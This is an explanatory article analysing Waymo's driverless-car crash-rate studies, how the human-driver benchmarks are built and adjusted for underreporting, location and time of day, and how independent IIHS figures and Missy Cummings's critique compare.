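# Waymo's crash-rate studies and the human benchmarks they use

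## What has Waymo compared, and what has it reported?

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities. It has published data on its cars' crashes since 2020. Since 2023, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon, Trent Victor and other Waymo researchers have also compared the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo regularly updates this comparison on a public web page, the Safety Impact Hub, where the figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, and Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,024.

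All of these are rider-only (RO) miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car or at remote controls. Despite the name, they include miles without a rider, such as trips to a depot or the next pickup. Remote staff can answer a car's request for help with a confusing scene, but they do not drive the car. The count excludes miles with a safety driver in the front seat because what the software did can't be cleanly separated from what the person did.

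### Which crashes count

Waymo files its crash reports under a federal rule, the Standing General Order (SGO). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has used it since 2021 to make companies that run automated vehicles report their crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* that companies originally had to report any known or alleged crash on a public road that caused any property damage, injury or death, if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Waymo's early reports therefore include a collision with a cardboard box. Companies also had to report crashes to which their car allegedly contributed without touching anything. In one, a fire engine steering around a stopped Waymo allegedly hit another car.

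NHTSA raised the threshold in its third amendment to the order, in effect from June 16, 2025. According to the hub's release notes (Waymo, 2025), a company must now report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage must still be reported if they involve only one vehicle, or if the automated car struck the other vehicle or object. For example, if a driver hits a stationary Waymo and does $600 of damage, the crash no longer needs a report, but it would if the Waymo had hit the other car. No set of human crash data follows this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of crashes involving any damage with a human rate. Waymo expects no effect on its figures for more serious outcomes, because crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag must still be reported regardless of the damage.

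Before calculating a rate, Waymo excludes reported crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a valid parking space, because police data on human drivers do not count such vehicles either. It keeps all other crashes, whoever was at fault, and divides their number by the distance driven to get a rate in incidents per million miles (IPMM). Companies do not report mileage under the order, so the distance comes from Waymo itself.

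The other side of the comparison is the human benchmark, the crash rate that human drivers would be expected to have over the same miles in the same areas, which Waymo's researchers derive from police crash records and traffic estimates. The percentage reduction is then

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human benchmark rate).

Waymo now concentrates on three outcomes.

- **Any-injury-reported crash:** someone reports an injury, however slight, to any person inside or outside the Waymo car.
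- **Airbag-deployment crash:** an airbag fires in any vehicle involved. Waymo's own airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, so empty cars do not lower this count as they might lower the count of injuries.
- **Serious-injury-or-worse crash:** police record an incapacitating injury or a death.

Waymo identifies crashes with serious or fatal injuries in two steps. It requests the police report for each crash that it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, then counts the crash if police recorded an injury of that severity. Waymo does not do this check for crashes it first reported as "moderate", and it lists a case as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication. Serious crashes are so rare in the data that one or two such cases could visibly change the result.

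### The studies, from Phoenix to 56.7 million miles

Waymo's first large release, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), listed collisions around Phoenix. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* added a second set of counts in 2023. Later that year, a 7.1-million-mile study by Kusano and colleagues made the first comparison with a human crash rate. Much the same team extended that comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

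| Source | Miles and places | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwall and colleagues | 6.1 million with trained operators, 65,000 driverless; Phoenix area | Every contact, actual or simulated | 18 actual, 29 simulated; no human rate |
| Waymo, 2023 | 1 million rider-only; several cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco | Every contact | 20 contacts, no reported injuries; no human rate |
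| Kusano and colleagues (2023) | 7.14 million rider-only; Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Police-reported; any injury | 55% fewer; 80% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues (2025) | 56.7 million rider-only; the same cities and Austin | Any injury, airbag, serious injury; eleven crash types | All three lower; 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Waymo's hub, June 2026 | 271.3 million rider-only; the same cities and Atlanta | Any injury; airbag; serious injury | 82% fewer; 82% fewer; 95% fewer |

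The Phoenix paper differs from the later studies in that nearly all its miles were driven in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, ready to take over. An operator who took over may have prevented a crash, so a plain count of collisions would make the software look safer than it was. Schwall and colleagues therefore simulated what would have happened without the intervention. They took the software version that had been running at the time, supplied it with the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. Then they checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced that path with a modeled human reaction, such as braking after a delay, and checked again. More than 99.9% of the interventions led to no simulated contact.

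That left 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In eight of them, an airbag fired or would have fired in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. The results therefore depend heavily on Waymo's proprietary model of how people react, which produced only one response to each situation, although real drivers' responses vary. The only contact in the 65,000 driverless miles occurred when another car rear-ended a Waymo, and the striking car's airbag fired. Schwall and colleagues compared their mix of collision types with national statistics, but they did not calculate a human crash rate for the same driving.

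By January 2023, Waymo's cars had driven a million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo reported no injuries over that distance and two collisions that met the criteria for a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow. It also listed 18 minor contacts, including one in which the wind blew a plastic sign into a car. In more than half of the 20 events, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo. A million miles without an injury is weak evidence, because human drivers would also cover that distance without an injury crash about 6% of the time (e^−2.80 ≈ 0.06) at the human rate Waymo's researchers used in their next study, 2.80 injury crashes per million miles.

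The study of 7.14 million miles, through October 2023, added a human crash rate for comparison. Three quarters of the driving was in Phoenix and most of the rest in San Francisco, with only 47,000 miles in Los Angeles. Kusano and colleagues counted 15 police-reported crashes, or 2.1 per million miles, which is 55% below the human benchmark of 4.68. They counted four crashes with injuries, or 0.6 per million miles, which is 80% below the benchmark of 2.80. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are wide, at 22% to 77% for police-reported crashes and 44% to 96% for crashes with injuries.

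In an earlier preprint of this study, Kusano and colleagues reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes and a rate of 0.41 IPMM, and the abstract on Waymo's research page still gives the old rate. The figures changed because of one crash in Phoenix. Waymo's report to NHTSA listed the severity of the injuries as "Unknown", and the researchers classified the case as having no injury in the preprint. But the written description mentioned reported injuries and a person "transported from the scene to a hospital for medical treatment". Kusano and colleagues counted it as an injury crash in the final version, which raised the total from three to four.

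The correction did not change the overall conclusion, but the Phoenix result was no longer statistically significant. The interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate now ran from 0.05 to 1.01, which includes 1, the value for no difference. Because reclassifying a single case had this effect, the 80% figure is best read as a sign of a large reduction whose size was still uncertain.

The same study contains a much less favorable comparison that gets less attention. For crashes with any damage or injury, Waymo's rate was 8.8 IPMM against an estimated human rate of 9.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 57% higher than the human estimate, at 16.5 against 10.5, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. About half of Waymo's crashes in this group changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Without those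 crashes, Waymo's overall rate was 54% lower than the human estimate, though the San Francisco result remained inconclusive. Kusano and colleagues drew no conclusion about minor crashes, reasoning that nobody knows how many of them human drivers leave unreported. That seems right to me, but it means the evidence for Waymo's advantage is mainly about crashes that injure people or deploy airbags.

By January 2025, Waymo's vehicles had driven 56.7 million rider-only miles, enough to test the rarer outcomes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes: any injury, airbag deployment and serious injury. They also sorted the crashes into eleven types, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate of one type of crash. Five types are collisions between vehicles: at intersections, front to rear, sideways between lanes, head-on, and while backing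 up. Three cover crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The other three are single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes (which follow from an earlier collision) and all remaining crashes.

Intersections accounted for the largest share of the improvement. Injury crashes there were 96% below the benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and airbag crashes were 91% below (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also below the benchmark by statistically significant margins, as were single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the eleven crash types, but for the rarer types there were too few crashes to reveal a moderate increase.

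### The hub and its current figures

Waymo opened the hub in September 2024 and has since changed both its data and its methods. In October 2024, according to Waymo's release notes, staff began reading the case descriptions for injuries of unknown severity, a type of case that had altered the 7.1-million-mile result. In the same release, Waymo introduced a spatial adjustment, which weights the human crash rate toward the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. Waymo added Austin to the comparison in March 2025. In June 2025, it added serious injuries and removed police-reported crashes from the main page because California's records miss many crashes that cause only property damage.

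*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, cites a hub total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so the cars added more than 90 million in the following six months. The release through June 2026 was still the latest in late November. The percentages have barely changed as the mileage has grown. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes in an earlier release, which then meant 544 fewer crashes and now means 841.

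The current figures imply three Waymo crashes with serious injuries, where the benchmark predicts about 58. The usual 95% Poisson interval around a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the interval doesn't account for errors in the benchmark.

The size of the reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury:

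| Crash type | Expected from benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Lateral (between lanes) | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The same Poisson calculation gives a range of about 85% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists. Intersections account for 389 of the 841 avoided injury crashes. Airbag crashes follow a similar pattern. Waymo had 12 at intersections, compared with an expected 241, and no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with an expected 54. The reduction in airbag crashes is only 41% for front-to-rear collisions, and the differences for head-on and secondary crashes are not statistically significant.

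Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the benchmark, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. In 15 of the 16 rear-end events that Schwall and colleagues described in 2020, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. The airbag data are consistent with this. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% when airbags in any vehicle count and 95% when only the Waymo's count, so in most of the airbag crashes that remain, only another vehicle's airbags deployed. These figures don't establish who was to blame, since a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a collision in which another driver hits it.

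Results also differ between cities, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 IPMM in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have nearly the same injury-crash rate in Phoenix (0.56) as in San Francisco (0.67), but the reported reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, almost entirely because the human benchmark is higher in San Francisco.

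## How is the human benchmark built, and how much do its adjustments matter?

The human benchmark is the number of human-driven vehicles that crash divided by the miles people drive. Nobody publishes either number for the kind of driving Waymo does, so its researchers start with a county's records and narrow them down. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method for Maricopa County (which contains Phoenix), San Francisco and Los Angeles, using public data for 2022. Waymo's hub still builds on those benchmarks.

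### From police reports to a crash rate

Arizona's transportation department supplied the police-reported crashes for Maricopa County, and a California Highway Patrol database supplied those for the other two counties. The denominator, vehicle miles traveled (VMT), came from state estimates by county and road type. These estimates don't separate cars from trucks, so federal tables provided the share driven by passenger vehicles.

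Scanlon and colleagues limited the benchmark to cars, vans and light trucks, because Waymo's fleet consists of passenger cars. When a police report didn't give a vehicle's type, they counted it as a fraction of a passenger vehicle (0.89 in San Francisco), equal to the passenger share among vehicles of known type. They also excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles, because Waymo's driverless service then ran only on surface streets. In California this meant excluding every state highway, including a few slow stretches that function as ordinary streets.

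The San Francisco figures show how each step changes the rate. The last row uses a multiplier from a later Waymo paper about where the company's cars drive.

| Step | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.39 |
| Surface streets only | 5,049 | 862 | 5.86 |
| Crashes with a reported injury | 3,426 | 862 | 3.98 |
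| After underreporting adjustment | 5,015 | 862 | 5.82 |
| After spatial adjustment (2024) | – | – | about 8.0 |

Waymo's cars have since begun to use freeways. Waymo says on the hub that it focuses on surface streets because it has few freeway miles, but it does not say whether it subtracts those miles from the 271.3 million. If the total includes them, the comparison slightly favors Waymo, because people crash less per mile on freeways. The county totals imply police-reported crash rates 24% to 45% lower on the roads that Scanlon and colleagues removed than on those they kept. If a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, for example, the benchmark would be roughly 2% to 5% too high. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have developed freeway benchmarks that would allow a matched comparison.

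### The underreporting adjustment

Waymo has to report any alleged injury, however slight, while many people with minor injuries never call the police. A study for NHTSA estimated that police never hear of 31.9% of non-fatal injury crashes. Scanlon and colleagues therefore scale up the non-fatal part of the human rate and leave fatal crashes alone:

adjusted injury rate = fatal rate + non-fatal injury rate ÷ (1 − 0.319)

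The division multiplies the non-fatal rate by 1.47. Of the 3,426 San Francisco vehicles in injury crashes, 34 were in fatal ones. The other 3,392 become 4,981, and adding the 34 back gives the total of 5,015 in the table.

Removing this adjustment lowers the benchmark on the hub's current figures from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark then falls from 82% to about 74% (1 − 0.67 ÷ 2.56). The same calculation lowers the reduction from 90% to 85% in San Francisco, from 71% to 58% in Phoenix and from 65% to 49% in Los Angeles. Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to consider both the adjusted and unadjusted versions, as bounds on the true effect. Waymo's main page shows only the adjusted version, and the unadjusted one is in a download file.

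The 32% figure is uncertain. It draws on a national telephone survey, insurance records and other sources, some more than a decade old, and Waymo gives no confidence interval for it. Waymo also acknowledges that underreporting may vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, uses a similar figure of about one third, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

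Waymo applies no such adjustment to airbag or serious-injury crashes. It has no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes, and police are more likely to learn of a crash that badly hurts someone. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police reports, it found that among people with severe injuries, 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists had no police report. Its definition of "severe" included any visit to a trauma center, so these figures don't apply directly to Waymo's serious-injury benchmark, but they suggest that the benchmark is too low. The airbag benchmark may also be too low, at least in California, where some police agencies don't pass on crashes without injuries. Either error would make Waymo look worse than it is compared with human drivers.

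For minor crashes, the adjustment for underreporting can determine whether Waymo's crash rate is above or below the human rate. NHTSA's study estimated that about 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, but an earlier study that recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors estimated 84%. Scanlon and colleagues used both estimates to calculate the human rate for crashes with any damage or injury. In San Francisco, the first estimate gives 10.5 crashes per million miles, the benchmark in the 7.1-million-mile study, where Waymo's rate was 16.5. The second gives 17.6, slightly above Waymo's rate.

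### The spatial adjustment

A county average treats all of a county's streets alike, but a ride-hailing service goes where its riders are, often to busy commercial districts. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into cells of about half a square mile and calculate a human crash rate for each. They then average the cells according to where Waymo drives:

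spatially adjusted benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell × human crash rate in cell)

Suppose a county has a quiet half with 2 crashes per million miles and a busy half with 6. If people do 80% of their driving in the quiet half, the county average is 2.8. If Waymo splits its miles evenly between the two halves, its benchmark is 4.0, the rate human drivers would have with the same split.

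Based on Waymo's driving through June 2024, the adjustment multiplied the human injury-crash rate by 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.34 in Los Angeles and 1.19 in Phoenix. For serious injuries, the multipliers were 1.47, 0.99 and 1.20. The adjustment does not always favor Waymo. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a relatively safe neighborhood, and the multiplier for police-reported crashes started below 1. An older fleet confined to the Phoenix suburb of Chandler had a multiplier of 1.01.

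The multipliers seem to have shrunk since 2024. Applying the 2024 multipliers to the 2022 rates would give injury benchmarks of about 8.0 in San Francisco, 3.0 in Los Angeles and 2.2 in Phoenix, but the hub now lists 6.71, 2.49 and 1.95. The most likely reason is that the service has spread into quieter areas, and Waymo now labels its San Francisco miles "San Francisco Bay Area".

The spatial adjustment raised the combined injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84, and the airbag benchmark by 18% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024. Those ratios allow a rough estimate of how much the current 82% reduction in injury crashes depends on the two adjustments. The estimate probably overstates the effect of the spatial adjustment, because its multipliers are smaller today.

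| Adjustments applied | Injury benchmark (IPMM) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as on the hub | 3.77 | 82% |
| Underreporting only | 2.92 | 77% |
| Spatial only | 2.56 | 74% |
| Neither | 1.99 | 66% |

The adjustments change the size of Waymo's advantage considerably, but the advantage remains without them. The airbag result depends on them even less, because it never had an underreporting adjustment, and without the spatial one the reduction would fall only from 82% to about 78%.

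The method's road-by-road traffic counts leave out local streets, so Chen and colleagues scale up the mileage on the counted roads to match the county total. This gives a cell with many uncounted local streets too few miles, and therefore too high a crash rate. They chose fairly large cells partly for this reason, and partly because police often record a crash's location imprecisely. Large cells blur the contrast between busy and quiet streets, so Chen and colleagues expect the adjustment to be too small, if anything.

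### Crashed vehicles, and the dispute with Missy Cummings

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, although official summaries usually count crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Dividing one crash by their combined 200 miles makes both look twice as safe. Waymo's rate avoids this problem because it counts each collision between a Waymo car and someone else's as a full crash and divides by Waymo's miles alone.

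Nationally, police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, while the rate for crashed vehicles is 78% higher, at 3.3. Scanlon and colleagues found that several published comparisons used the wrong unit. They also cite a 2021 review by Young that called the vehicle-level rate improper, but they say the review gave no physical or mathematical reason. The example of the two cars seems enough to show that the vehicle-level rate is the right one.

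One of the papers they criticize is by Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, whose results are much less favorable to Waymo. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported figures from her later research, which covers December 2021 to November 2023. Per 100 million miles, Waymo had about 1,000 crashes, rideshare drivers had nearly 1,400, and human drivers in general had 224 non-fatal crashes on non-interstate roads. Cummings told the magazine that Waymo was at best "on par with rideshare drivers", whom she called four to six times more dangerous than the average driver.

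Scanlon and colleagues had objected that an earlier conference paper of hers compared crashes with crashed vehicles and used national data without correcting for location. It also left fatal crashes out of the human count, though these are too rare to matter much. The reporting thresholds differed too, because her Waymo crashes came from reports under the SGO. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also points out that the SGO requires reports of crashes far below the level at which police get involved.

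The later figures seem to have the same problems. Her human rate of 224 is 2.24 per million miles. Multiplying that by 1.78 vehicles per crash gives about 4.0 crashed vehicles per million miles, which nearly matches the 4.10 that Scanlon and colleagues calculate for passenger vehicles off the interstates, so the 224 is almost certainly a count of crashes. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the human rate to 8.9 or 19.8, depending on the estimate used. Waymo's 1,000 is 10 per million miles. Her comparison put Waymo's rate at more than four times the average driver's, but after these corrections it is between half the average driver's rate and slightly above it.

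This removes the evidence that Waymo crashes more than the average driver, but doesn't show that it crashes less. According to Land Line, Cummings considered such comparisons scientifically invalid and focused on the causes of the crashes instead. She examined about 200 collisions involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. In nearly half of them, another driver rear-ended the automated car. She attributed many of these rear-end crashes to "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. The objections about units don't affect that argument, and Waymo's own figures also show the least improvement over the benchmark in front-to-rear collisions.

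### How much could be chance?

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. For the three serious-injury crashes in the current data, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the long-run average were 8.8, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, three or more would be equally unlikely. Relative to the 58 expected crashes (55 fewer ÷ 0.948), these limits give a reduction of 85% to 99%.

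For the percentage reductions, Waymo uses a related method that also allows for chance in the human data. This makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles. Using an earlier airbag result of 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles, Waymo shows that once the human data exceed 100 million miles, adding more barely narrows the confidence interval.

The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, but one can work out by hand how much such errors would matter. If the true serious-injury benchmark were 29 crashes, half of Waymo's figure of 58, the upper limit of 8.8 Waymo crashes would still mean a reduction of about 70%. If two more Waymo crashes turned out to be serious, for a total of five, the interval for the reduction against the original 58 would run from 80% to 97%.

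### What remains unadjusted or uncounted

Time of day is the largest known gap in the hub's benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that Waymo did 40.5% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. People crash more per mile at those hours, so adjusting the benchmark to match Waymo's hours raised the human rate by 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious injuries. Those estimates rely on traffic data from 2016 and cover only one city. The hub makes no such adjustment because its mileage data are annual averages, and the omission probably makes Waymo look worse relative to human drivers.

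*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) addresses the gap with a new source of mileage data. With this data, Waymo (2026) reports 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had at the same places, days and hours, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That is 2.8 fewer per million miles, compared with 3.1 fewer in the hub's current totals. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that matching the hours makes Waymo's advantage much larger.

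Other differences between the Waymo and human data could favor Waymo. Its cars stop operating in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand, while the human data include crashes in such weather. Chen and colleagues say these conditions are uncommon in Waymo's cities, so the effect should be small. The effect of the human data's age is harder to judge. Scanlon and colleagues urged caution in applying their 2022 rates to other years, because rates change. Between 2021 and 2022, the unadjusted injury rate rose from 3.79 to 3.98 in San Francisco and fell from 1.65 to 1.54 in Los Angeles. If people have been driving more safely since 2022, the benchmark is now too high.

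Waymo's rule of leaving out crashes in which nothing touched its car matches police practice. But if a Waymo stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, neither the Waymo data nor the human benchmark records the Waymo's role. Human drivers cause crashes like this too, so the exclusion favors Waymo only if its cars cause them more often.

Excluding parked Waymos should introduce little bias, because the human count also omits parked vehicles. The exclusion applies only to cars in a marked space or within 18 inches of a curb, so a crash still counts if another car hits a Waymo stopped in a traffic lane.

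Where the rules leave room for judgment, Waymo has sometimes chosen the classification less favorable to itself. In one case, a minibike rider fell off, and the empty bike tumbled into a Waymo's lane and hit the car. The collision with the Waymo did not cause the rider's minor injuries, but Waymo classed it as an injury crash because human crash databases would do the same.

The choice of outcome can also cause a mismatch. Scanlon and colleagues advise against comparing crashes in which a vehicle is towed, although police data record them well. People usually have a car towed because it won't drive, while a driverless car may need a tow after minor sensor damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also lists towing as a data pitfall.

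### The RAVE checklist

The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist now sets a written standard for many of these choices. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The 15 authors include several from Waymo, among them Scanlon, Kusano and Trent Victor, but also Eric Teoh and David Kidd of IIHS, Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan.

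The checklist recommends that researchers match the two sets of data as closely as the sources allow, both in what counts as a crash and in where the driving took place. Waymo cites the checklist as its reason for starting to count injuries of unknown severity. The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In its example, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by 50%, while an equal gain from 750,000 to 1 million cuts them by 25%.

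Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard, and its researchers published an assessment of how their 56.7-million-mile study meets it. Waymo staff helped write the checklist and also did the grading, so the assessment is most useful as a list of choices for others to check. Others can check these choices because Waymo publishes the crash identifiers, the mileage and the human crash counts for each cell.

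## Do outside data give the same answer?

Researchers outside Waymo used a different method and found a similar overall advantage, although their figures for San Francisco are much less favorable. The most detailed check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which the insurer-funded IIHS conducted and paid for. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and Kidd had helped Waymo staff write the RAVE checklist, but no Waymo staff co-wrote this study.

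### How IIHS counted the crashes

Waymo's researchers account for unreported human crashes by raising the human rate. Teoh and colleagues left the human rate unadjusted and removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. They began with 1,692 reports that all operators filed under the SGO between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then cut these to 736, mostly by removing incidents in which the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or what happened did not count as a crash (for example, a parking gate arm coming down on the car).

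The three researchers then read the narratives and judged, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and company name, whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. A deployed airbag was always enough to count a crash as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually wasn't. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total, and kept both groups. Waymo's cars had 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

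Those 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles are a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on non-freeway roads, so Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Fourteen of the 64 crashes had a known injury, a rate of 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers. In seven more, the injury severity was unknown. If all seven involved an injury, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 81%.

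The main weakness is that the result depends on subjective judgments about short, often redacted narratives that the operators wrote themselves. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of those 308.

Two checks suggest that the researchers were a little generous to Waymo. SGO reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes". Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, which would put Waymo 59% below the human rate. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang had a language model apply a similar test, and it rated 27% of the crashes as reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. Raising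 Waymo's count in the same proportion would put it about 61% below the human rate. Both checks are rough because they use shares from all operators combined.

### Results by city and crash type

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | All crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 76% fewer |
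| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 78% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more | None for Waymo |

The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. A Poisson interval around a count of two runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate.

The mix of cities has little effect on the overall figure, even though more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and human miles were spread differently. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%, and the reduction in injury crashes from 81% to 79%.

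Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 61% fewer crashes at an angle, the type typical of intersections. In two-vehicle crashes, they ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is relevant to Cummings's argument about phantom braking. If sudden stops were causing a great many rear-end collisions, other drivers would probably hit Waymo's cars from behind unusually often, and IIHS found no sign of that. But the interval for that ratio (0.35 to 1.03) barely includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't firmly establish that Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often.

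Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers for only one crash type, collisions with cyclists, at 1.19 times the human rate. That estimate is based on three Waymo crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 ranges from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. The hub's later figure of nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65 is far more informative.

IIHS did not have independent mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues used the figures from Waymo's 56.7-million-mile study. An error in those figures would make the crash rate wrong too, but 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. The researchers could not calculate a rate for other companies, such as Cruise, which had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes over an unknown distance. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),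 the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo told Axios that it supports stronger reporting requirements.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

IIHS and Waymo are furthest apart on San Francisco, where Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS finds 76% fewer. Waymo's rate is 0.31 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 0.67 on the hub, which counts even slight alleged injuries. The human rates differ much more, at 1.27 in the IIHS study and 6.71 on the hub. The table shows the steps from the lower human rate to the higher one, using county rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated.

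| Human injury-crash rate for San Francisco | Per million miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, urbanized area, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | – |
| IIHS, urbanized area, 2022 only | 1.39 | × 1.1 |
| San Francisco County, passenger vehicles, 2022 | 3.98 | × 2.9 |
| With underreporting adjustment | 5.82 | × 1.5 |
| Hub's current benchmark, with spatial adjustment | 6.71 | × 1.2 |

The small first step comes from the mileage data. The area's recorded traffic rose 29% in 2024 while the number of injury crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect that a data error or a change in state reporting caused the increase.

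Most of the gap comes from the choice of area. IIHS used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's service in those years stayed roughly within San Francisco County. In 2022 the county had about 30% of the urbanized area's injury-crash involvements but only about 10% of its miles driven. By these figures, the rest of the area had only 1.1 involvements per million miles, compared with nearly 4 in the county. The shares are approximate because the two studies exclude slightly different roads and IIHS counts all types of vehicle. The difference in vehicle types can't explain much of the gap, though, since limiting the county's police-reported rate to passenger vehicles raises it by only 4%.

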